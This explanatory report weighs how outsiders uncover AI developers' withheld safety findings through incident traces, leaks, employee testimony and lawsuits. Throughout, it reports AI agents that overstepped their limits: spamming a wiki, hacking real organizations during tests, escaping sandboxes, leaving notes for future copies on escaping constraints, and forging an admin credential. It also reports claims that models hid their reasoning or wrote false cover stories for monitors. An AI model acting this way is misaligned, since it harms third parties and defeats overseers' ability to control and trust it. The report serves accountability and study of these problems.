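Each item is weak evidence on its own, except the visits from OpenAI's addresses, which are hard to fake. Together they made a good case that the agents were OpenAI's. TechSpot noted that nobody had independently confirmed this, but OpenAI soon acknowledged it. Its statement, printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, described the incident as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites".

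The researchers also inferred that OpenAI's employees had discovered the activity in June and stopped it. This remains unproven, and the main evidence for it is the last two rows of the table. The agents' return in July is slight evidence against it, since a company that had found the problem would presumably have tried to stop it for good. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI on September 9 when it learned that its agents were using other websites this way.

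OpenAI said it "considered the wiki incident to be an instance of misalignment" similar to others it had already shared, which implies that it knew about the incident before the researchers published. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. Both accounts are consistent with OpenAI discovering the incident in either June or August.

The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. The report's date would show the latest point at which OpenAI could have found out.

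OpenAI argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehavior, and it pointed to its earlier publications describing agents using the internet in unintended ways. That is a reasonable defense against the charge that it hid the general problem, but it doesn't explain why the company left out an incident in which its agents filled somebody else's website with thousands of posts.

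After the discovery, volunteers began searching for other sites. By September 10, they had found likely agent activity on at least 14, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were only a few posts, and the volunteers couldn't connect most of the new sites to any company. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Later that month, it said that some of its agents had used public wiki pages as message boards, which makes the volunteers' claims more plausible but doesn't confirm any particular site.

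False alarms are more likely in this kind of search than in the original case. The volunteers know what they are looking for, and a few odd posts on an abandoned page could come from another company's agents, a hobbyist's or an ordinary spam program. A name such as "OpenAIResearcher" became much weaker evidence once the newspapers printed it.

### A contractor shared by several developers

An incident at one developer can also be a clue about others that use the same contractor. Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, runs hacking tests for several developers. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during such tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected.

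| Developer | When the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | August 4 | Irregular found a case, and OpenAI published it |
| Meta | August | Meta confirmed a report by The Information |
| Google | September | Google confirmed a press report |

The victims contributed little to uncovering these incidents. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of the three organizations told Anthropic they had not detected the activity, which dated back as far as April. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

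On July 30, then, an outsider could have reasoned from the cause of the incidents. A fault in one of Anthropic's own systems would have said little about its competitors. A misunderstanding with a contractor over whether a test environment is connected to the internet could happen with any of that contractor's clients. The next steps would have been:

1. List the developers that use the contractor, starting with those whose system cards mention it.
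2. Check which of them had it run the same kind of test.
3. Ask each developer whether it has reviewed all of those runs, for which dates, and what it found.
4. Ask the contractor whether it has checked its own records and notified every client.

The first step would have identified OpenAI at once, because its February system card describes Irregular's tests. OpenAI disclosed its case five days after Anthropic did. In OpenAI's case, a model had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the test. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*) that developers and testers had not fully agreed on procedures for tests with internet access, so the two sides had different expectations.

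The second disclosure should have changed an outsider's estimate considerably, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider initially gives any client of the contractor a 5% chance of having had such an incident. After Anthropic's disclosure, the outsider considers two explanations equally likely: the problem was peculiar to Anthropic, and other clients still have a 5% chance, or it was common to the contractor's tests, and each of them has a 60% chance. The estimate for another client, such as Meta, rises to about 33%. When OpenAI then reports a similar case, the second explanation becomes 92% likely, and the estimate for Meta rises to about 56%.

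At that point, it would have been well worth asking Meta and Google directly. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems and changed something there. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Google also traced its incident to a test environment that someone had left connected to the internet.

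None of this would have justified accusing Meta or Google of concealment in early August. The 56% in the example is the chance that an incident had occurred, and a developer might not have found it yet. Anthropic took more than three months to discover its own. The four confirmed cases also don't show how reliable the method is, because companies without incidents had nothing to confirm and no journalist wrote about them. Four incidents would be a much less impressive record if Irregular had ten similar clients than if it had only four.

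A developer that has searched its records and published the results may still have missed something. On August 10, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it believed it had identified every unauthorized action by its models and, if not, what prevented a complete accounting (Office of Representative Casar (2026)). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January, three months before the earliest of the three already disclosed.

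Anthropic said that it had used an AI agent to search the transcripts so that it could disclose incidents quickly, and that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that Anthropic found these tests in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. METR's involvement helped even before it had read anything, because Anthropic had to gather its records more carefully to hand them over.

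### Tens of thousands of incidents

By late September, dozens of cases were known. On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents, many of them not public. The figure came from unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* repeated it from the Axios report, so it isn't a second confirmation.

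The number is based on a very broad definition, which covers any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, so it does not by itself prove concealment on an enormous scale. According to Mills, it includes failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any real-world harm.

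A rough calculation suggests that the figure is plausible and less alarming than it looks. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape from a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. Mills's sources said that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and escape attempts are only one of the behaviors they count.

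Many of these incidents may be partly public, counted in a percentage in a system card. Anthropic's card shows how often the model tried to escape in those tests, though nobody has described each attempt. But a rate measured in artificial tests doesn't show which websites or companies an agent affected in real-world use. The Axios report doesn't give the number of incidents that happened in real-world use.

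The figure also shouldn't be compared directly with the other totals, because each counts something different and all three could be correct. California's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents concerns a loss of control during testing at one company. The more than 100 notices OpenAI had sent by October count organizations, and a single incident could affect several. The figure of tens of thousands counts individual actions at two companies.

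According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Australian hearing that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialized processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Outsiders cannot repeat that review, even if they know that many incidents remain to be found.

### Findings that never leave the company

Victims, researchers and journalists can reveal only what leaves a trace outside the developer, and most negative findings leave none. For example, if a model gives dangerously good advice about pathogens in a test, or learns to deceive the software that monitors it, no server log at another company will show it.

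Even in the Hugging Face case, outsiders would have missed much of what happened without OpenAI's cooperation. AI agents had taken over one of OpenAI's internal systems by early July, and OpenAI staff had seen some warning signs in May. The only sign of this outside the company was apparently a July 6 report from OpenAI to the maker of the affected software about a flaw in it. The maker could have known about the flaw without knowing that agents had found and used it.

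This skews the sample of incidents that become public. They are mostly intrusions, and they are discovered most easily when the victim has a capable security team, as Hugging Face did, or when the traces are on a public page. Someone who judged developers by these cases alone would overestimate the share of safety problems that involve hacking. They would also think well of a developer that kept its agents securely contained, even if its internal test results were worse than anyone else's.

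## Leaks and the testimony of current and former employees

When a negative finding leaves no trace outside the company, someone inside usually knows about it. Employees run the tests, read the transcripts and attend the meetings where managers decide what to publish. If one of them talks or passes a document to a journalist, outsiders can learn of a result that no victim or outside evaluator could have revealed.

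A leaked document is usually the best evidence of this kind because its wording is fixed and the company can be pressed to say whether it is genuine, though it may be a draft or out of date. A first-hand account from a named person is the next best, because readers can check what job the person held and what they could have seen. Readers can't check this for an anonymous account, because only the journalist knows who the sources are. A resignation over a general worry rarely points to a particular finding, even if the worry is sincere.

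Several anonymous sources are better than one only if they learned the same thing separately. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and an insider is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. If four insiders who each saw the finding themselves make the claim, the chance rises to 90%. If all four heard about it from the same colleague, they count as one source, and the chance rises only to 25%.

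For any insider's claim, it helps to ask:

1. Did the person see the finding, or hear about it from someone else?
2. Can a document or some other record confirm it?
3. What does the person gain or risk by speaking?
4. What did the company say, and did it deny the claim itself or answer a different one?

### The leaked rules for Meta's chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behavior when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters story, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to produce false medical information. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff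 had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. The confirmation established that the passages had existed, but not how they got into the document. Several departments had signed off on the text, which makes a mistake harder to believe, though one is possible in a document that long. In a letter to Meta, Senator Ed Markey called the inclusion of the passage "inexplicable".

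The leak showed what Meta had permitted its chatbots to do, but not how often they did it. Other evidence on that came from The Wall Street Journal, which had already reported that the chatbots flirted with teenagers, and from Stone, who acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta declined to provide the revised rules, so outsiders couldn't check the correction.

Reuters later obtained Meta documents that contained measurements as well as rules. The Pulitzer Prizes' page on the winning reporting, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, mentions an internal estimate that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. That figure is about advertising, not AI models, but an outsider would need a similar leaked internal number to prove that an AI developer had a particular bad result.

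### Complaints about publishing at OpenAI

Several people have accused OpenAI of restricting unfavorable research, but nobody has produced a paper that it blocked. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024, made one of the earliest public complaints. He told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. He also said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

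Kokotajlo was well placed to see this, but he gave Goldman no example of a paper that OpenAI had stopped. He was also a committed critic of the company by then and had just co-signed a letter attacking its position on a California safety bill. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" crucial, but it did not address his claim about publishing.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced his departure two months later, saying that the limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes his explanation that OpenAI had become very high-profile and reviewed its output "from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him. He was describing heavy review, which could also delay papers that reflect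 well on OpenAI.

Brundage had some reason to be polite. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his next project, and that he listed chief executive Sam Altman among the people who commented on drafts of his announcement. His complaint is more credible because he was on good terms with the company. OpenAI's spokesperson wished him well and, in the statement Meyer printed, did not dispute what he said about publishing.

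In December 2025, Wired cited four anonymous sources who said that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left that September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. In an internal farewell message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

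Wired also obtained a memo that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff after Cunningham left. According to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, Kwon wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but was "not just a research institution" and should also build solutions. OpenAI responded publicly that it had only expanded the team's scope.

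The memo shows that Cunningham's criticism reached senior management, which took it seriously enough to reply, but it doesn't show that OpenAI suppressed anything. Kwon's position might delay bad news if researchers had to wait until the company had a solution to offer, but he didn't say they had to wait. Cunningham, who now works at METR, declined to comment to Wired, so the public knows his complaint only from other people's descriptions.

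OpenAI's publications only partly fit the accusation. In 2023, its researchers co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, which estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers. Around the time of the Wired article, the economics team was promoting a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Between the two, however, OpenAI published GDPval, which compared AI models from several companies, including its own, with professionals in 44 occupations and found the best models approaching expert quality, a result unlikely to reassure those professionals. To settle the matter, an outsider would need a list of all the studies the team had finished, published or not.

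The accounts of Brundage and Cunningham support each other to some extent, because OpenAI's economic researchers were on Brundage's team before they moved to a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. This overlap also makes the accounts less independent, since former colleagues talk to one another.

Readers also need to check the original wording, because retellings tend to make a claim sound stronger. Wired's sources said that Cunningham described a tension between research and advocacy. In Gizmodo's version, he wrote that the team was "pretty much" functioning as an advocacy arm, and in Futurism's *Closed Book* this became a "propaganda arm". Someone who read all three articles might think that three outlets had confirmed the story, when Gizmodo and Futurism were repeating Wired's report.

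Outsiders can learn less about withheld findings from other departures. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, said in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Steven Adler, another safety researcher, accused AI laboratories of a "very risky gamble". Both men knew the field, so their judgment deserves some weight, but neither remark mentions a result that OpenAI didn't publish. Such a resignation is more useful as a lead, because an outsider can find out which tests the person worked on and look for them in the next system card.

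### Tracing one employee's remark

Three days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, an anonymous OpenAI employee told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while." This was weak evidence on its own, because *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quoted only one such employee, who gave no dates.

Some support was already public. On July 20, OpenAI had announced that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model got out of its sandbox. Reuters then reported more details from its own anonymous sources. In the version CTech published, three people said that an agent had left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and one said that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. Reuters couldn't establish whether these events were linked to the attack.

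OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples when asked, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. An outsider can learn almost nothing from a denial like this, because it could refer to a wrong date or to the entire story.

Within two weeks, Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, had confirmed part of the account. He told the Black Hat conference that the July escape was the models' second, and that staff had not realized it had happened until Hugging Face announced the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In its August report, OpenAI then described the warning signs of May and June. It also described a model that found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging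 Face breach*, 2026).

The employee was therefore right that there had been earlier incidents, and "a while" meant at least about two months. Incidents that came out later are weaker support for the employee's claim. For example, the employee can't have had the Australian Medicare breach in mind, because OpenAI apparently hadn't found it yet.

The same employee told Booth that OpenAI patched each escape route but could not anticipate everything "a creative AI can do". This claim also held up in September, when an agent in a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

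At least one anonymous claim from that week seems to have been wrong. Bloomberg reported that three models had taken part in the attack, including one that a source described as not properly aligned. OpenAI's report and the outside investigators both counted two. Their counts are much better evidence than one unnamed person's word, though not quite proof, because both relied on the same OpenAI data.

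### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

The broadest anonymous account so far is Mills (November 2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some employees wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

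The sources' most specific claims are that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A developer that measured this behavior and did not report it would be withholding a finding of the most serious kind.

But Mills doesn't say which models did this, in which tests or how often, and doesn't separate Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. Some of the sources work outside both companies, so they may not have seen any results. The one researcher Mills quotes directly was predicting that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Two dozen sources are also a small share of the two companies' employees, and worried people have more reason to call a journalist, so the article can't show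 how common the worry is.

Public evidence supports parts of the story:

- **Unreleased models exist.** Anthropic described one in August, which it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company used it heavily and had no plans to release it, but said that it routinely trained experimental models it never meant to release. It reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than an earlier one that year.
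- **Models are getting harder to monitor.** OpenAI's own tests of Astra showed this, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported it when the model came out. Astra's card does not establish that unreleased models invent cover stories.
- **Models act outside their instructions.** The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.
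- **Researchers are worried.** In August, a single source had told Axios of "real concern internally", as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported. Anthropic's alignment lead has said publicly that development is becoming too fast to keep safe.

The general worry was therefore already known. The new and important part of the article is its claim about cover stories, which outsiders can't check.

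OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies Mills printed, neither company denied the claims about hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Mills's article also contained no response from executives to the charge that they would put profits ahead of safety. A company can have good reasons not to discuss an unreleased model, so the lack of a denial only slightly supports the claims.

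### What keeps insiders quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong financial reason to say nothing. Its exit agreements, in use since at least 2019, included a promise never to criticize the company, and people who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and told the journalist Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024.

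Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

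Some of OpenAI's former staff had signed away the right to criticize the company, so an outsider who took their lack of public criticism before May 2024 as a good sign could have been misled. Kokotajlo's interview with Goldman, Brundage's announcement and Adler's warning all came after OpenAI had dropped those terms.

Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply. A former employee can usually say that safety gets too little attention, but describing an unpublished test result may breach a contract and lead to a lawsuit. Insiders therefore have a legal reason to be vague, and outsiders can't tell from a vague warning alone whether the person has something specific to report.

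Equity can also discourage current employees from speaking out, even without a special clause. Anthropic is now a listed company, and its shares fell below their initial offering price in premarket trading on the day Mills's article appeared. The article may not have caused the fall, but employees who own shares can lose money from bad news, so their warnings are somewhat more credible. Those who leave for a rival or a safety organization may have the opposite incentive.

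### What protects them

SB 53 has given some insiders legal protection since January 2026. Developers may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to deal with it, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

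The part about violations is more useful for exposing withheld findings. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a tester who knows that a system card misstates a dangerous result can take the evidence to the attorney general.

The protection has large gaps, though. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an economist in Cunningham's position would not qualify. It also doesn't cover talking to journalists, so the people who spoke to Booth and Mills could not have relied on it for those conversations, even if they had serious violations to report. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly for reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a company can often withhold a bad result without breaking any law.

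As with companies' incident reports, the public can't obtain employees' reports through records requests and will get only anonymized yearly totals, so it may never learn what an employee reported. An insider who wants the public to know about a finding still has to risk going to the press or wait to be called as a witness, as some were in Musk v. Altman. After Mills's article, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees who had raised the alarm.

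### How the claims have held up

| Claim | Who made it | What came out later | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules allowed romantic conversations with children | Leaked document, obtained by Reuters | Meta confirmed the document and removed the passages | Confirmed |
| OpenAI had related incidents before the Hugging Face attack | One anonymous employee, to Booth | Dalton's talk and OpenAI's report described them | Confirmed |
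| OpenAI realized that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement | Two anonymous people, to Reuters | Dalton and OpenAI's timeline agreed | Confirmed |
| Agents had left notes for other agents | Three anonymous people, to Reuters | OpenAI's report described such messages | Confirmed |
| Monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests | One anonymous person, to Reuters | OpenAI made only a general denial | Undecided |
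| Three models took part in the attack | One anonymous person, to Bloomberg | OpenAI and outside investigators counted two | Contradicted |
| OpenAI's publishing limits had become too restrictive | Brundage, by name | OpenAI did not dispute it, but no document confirms it | Undecided |
| OpenAI became reluctant to publish bad economic news | Four anonymous people, to Wired | OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope | Undecided |
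| Unreleased models write false reasoning to satisfy monitors | More than two dozen anonymous people, to Mills | Neither company addressed it | Undecided |

Four of these nine claims turned out to be right, one was apparently wrong, and four remain unresolved. The number of sources made little difference. One employee's remark to Time was confirmed within weeks, while the claims with the most sources are still unresolved. The confirmed claims were all about a document or an event that the company later acknowledged. In the three OpenAI cases, OpenAI was investigating an attack that another company had already made public. A company faces no such pressure to confirm a claim about a blocked economics paper or an internal test of a model that nobody outside has used.

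## What courts, lawmakers and securities filings bring out

A company can ignore a journalist's question about an unpublished test much more easily than it can ignore a court. During discovery, a stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A judge can order a company to produce its records and punish it for refusing. Lawmakers and investors also ask AI developers for information, but they usually have less power to compel an answer.

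### How a private document becomes public

In a US federal court, a company's internal document usually reaches the public in these steps.

1. One side requests documents on a subject, such as the minutes of a safety board. The other side can object that the request is too broad or irrelevant, or that it covers confidential legal advice. A judge settles any dispute.
2. Lawyers question witnesses under oath before the trial. Such a session is called a deposition, and it normally lasts up to seven hours.
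3. The judge issues a protective order, under which each side can mark documents as confidential. The opposing lawyers can use these documents but can't publish them.
4. A lawyer attaches some of the documents to a court filing. The company can ask the judge to seal them, but it has to give reasons.
5. The lawyers show some documents to the jury as exhibits, and the public can usually see those.

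Most documents never get past the third step, and those that do are a biased sample, because each side picks the ones that help it. Suppose a company's safety board should have reviewed 50 releases and the company bypassed it three times. The plaintiff will present those three cases, and the company will present some of the other 47. Someone who follows the whole trial will learn that the company sometimes bypassed the board, but not that the rate was 6%.

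The subject of the lawsuit also limits what comes out. A lawyer in a contract dispute has little use for the results of a biology test. If the two sides settle, they stop exchanging documents, and the protective order usually stays in force.

Depositions are often more informative than press reports about them, because a reader can see exactly what the witness was asked. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which a reader reposted online in plain text, comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had voted to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The transcript lists separate lawyers for Musk's side, OpenAI, Microsoft and Sutskever, none of whom had the job of finding out how safe OpenAI's models were.

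### Safety review at OpenAI, under oath

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Safety was relevant because Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had neglected it along with the rest of its mission, and because they wanted the jury to doubt Altman's honesty. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jurors that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

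Much of the safety evidence concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body responsible for reviewing new models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*).

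Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Her answer is strong evidence of what she believed. OpenAI's lawyers would know whether they had cleared the model, but a company can often keep its lawyers' advice out of discovery.

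Molo raised what was probably the same episode with David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (Piedmont Exedra). But his answer assumed Molo's facts were true, so it isn't evidence for them. Musk's side had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour, and he estimated his earnings from the case at $300,000 to $375,000.

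The jury also watched parts of a deposition by Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member who resigned after Altman returned. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." In Piedmont Exedra's account, she made broad complaints about lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises.

A book by the journalist Keach Hagey makes a more specific accusation. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. It says Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. In NDTV's *Pattern Of Lying*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, Toner similarly found that the committee had never approved the most controversial features. Both accounts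 depend on what Toner discovered, so they support each other less than they seem to. The committee's dated approvals would be better evidence than either account.

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had given OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune (2024)). In the deposition that the jury saw two years later, she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto in The Verge. If the early reviews were slapdash, the safety board's approval would not have proved much about a model's safety.

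The exhibit that attracted the most attention was a text exchange from the days after Altman's firing, in which he asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad" and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune (2026)). The exchange became a popular internet joke, but it had nothing to do with safety tests. Lawyers choose exhibits to persuade a jury, and journalists then choose the ones that make good stories, so a dull table of test results could easily be left out.

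### Cross-examination and the outcome

OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. This weakens Musk's claim to be defending safety, but it doesn't bear on whether Microsoft skipped the review.

News outlets reported Campbell's testimony about money differently. TechCrunch reported that she acknowledged OpenAI probably needed significant funding to reach its goal of building AGI. Piedmont Exedra reported her saying that commercial products required great computing power, but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Both may be accurate reports of different answers. Piedmont Exedra's long article on her testimony also didn't mention India, so anyone who relied on it alone would have missed the part most relevant to this subject.

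Altman denied trying to "steal a charity" and defended the for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that every other important witness corroborated Altman, which is hard to reconcile with Murati's deposition. Murati's criticism of Altman is more credible because she wasn't simply on Musk's side. She also recalled him "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported.

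Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* (2026) counted the dismissal of a separate xAI lawsuit in June as his second defeat by the company in a month. The loss in his own case is little guide to the safety evidence, because OpenAI had argued that he waited too long to sue and that his donations came with no conditions. A court could accept either argument without deciding whether Campbell or Murati was right.

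### The India test, from complaint to testimony

Sworn evidence can take years to appear. Outsiders had seen traces of the India episode more than three years before Campbell testified.

| Date | What became public | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Users in India complain on a Microsoft forum about a chatbot in Bing | |
| February 2023 | Journalists report the complaints | It had tested a chat feature based on "earlier models" |
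| June 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just left OpenAI, says that Microsoft tested a new Bing in India without the safety board's approval | The tests used no OpenAI models |
| March 2025 | An extract from Hagey's book repeats the story | |
| April 2026 | The New Yorker reports that the test used GPT-4 | It confirms that it tested GPT-4 in India |
| May 2026 | Campbell testifies | |

Futurism credited the writer Gary Marcus with pointing out the forum complaints. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020. Even if that was true, it may have left out the important part, because a test that began with older models could later have switched to GPT-4.

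Kokotajlo gave a second-hand account in a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald. He said some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that he had been told Microsoft lacked the safety board's approval. He added that the board later learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

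According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft confirmed after the New Yorker investigation that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If so, its earlier denial was wrong, though Shaw may have believed it. A careful reader in 2024 would probably have believed it too, because it was specific and came from the company that had run the test, while Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him.

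Campbell testified about 23 months after Kokotajlo's claim appeared and about three and a half years after the test. Microsoft had already changed its answer a month earlier, when it confirmed the test, but her testimony added a named witness whom the other side could question. Business Today (2025) had already presented the India test as part of the story behind Altman's firing, so the link to OpenAI's board was also public by then.

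It is still unclear what Altman himself withheld. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead anyway, and OpenAI's leaders didn't hear about it at the time. McCauley learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Other accounts blame him for not telling the board. That criticism is fair only if he knew about the test by the meeting, which a dated email or message could settle.

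### Meta's research and the chatbot lawsuits

Lawsuits over social media have produced a closer parallel to a withheld AI safety finding. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by US school districts that were suing Meta and other social media companies. The districts' lawyers had used discovery to obtain documents about Project Mercury, a study Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. According to the lawyers, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers alleged that Meta then ended the project without publishing the result, and that some of its researchers thought the result was sound.

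Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. The objection is plausible, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But Meta could have published the result and explained the flaw.

The filings nearly prove that Meta withheld a finding, but the two sides disagree about why it didn't publish the result. When the story broke, outsiders couldn't check the context because the underlying documents were still sealed and they had only the passages that the districts' lawyers had chosen to quote. Meta objected that the request to unseal the documents was too broad. Even with discovery, the result took about five years to come out.

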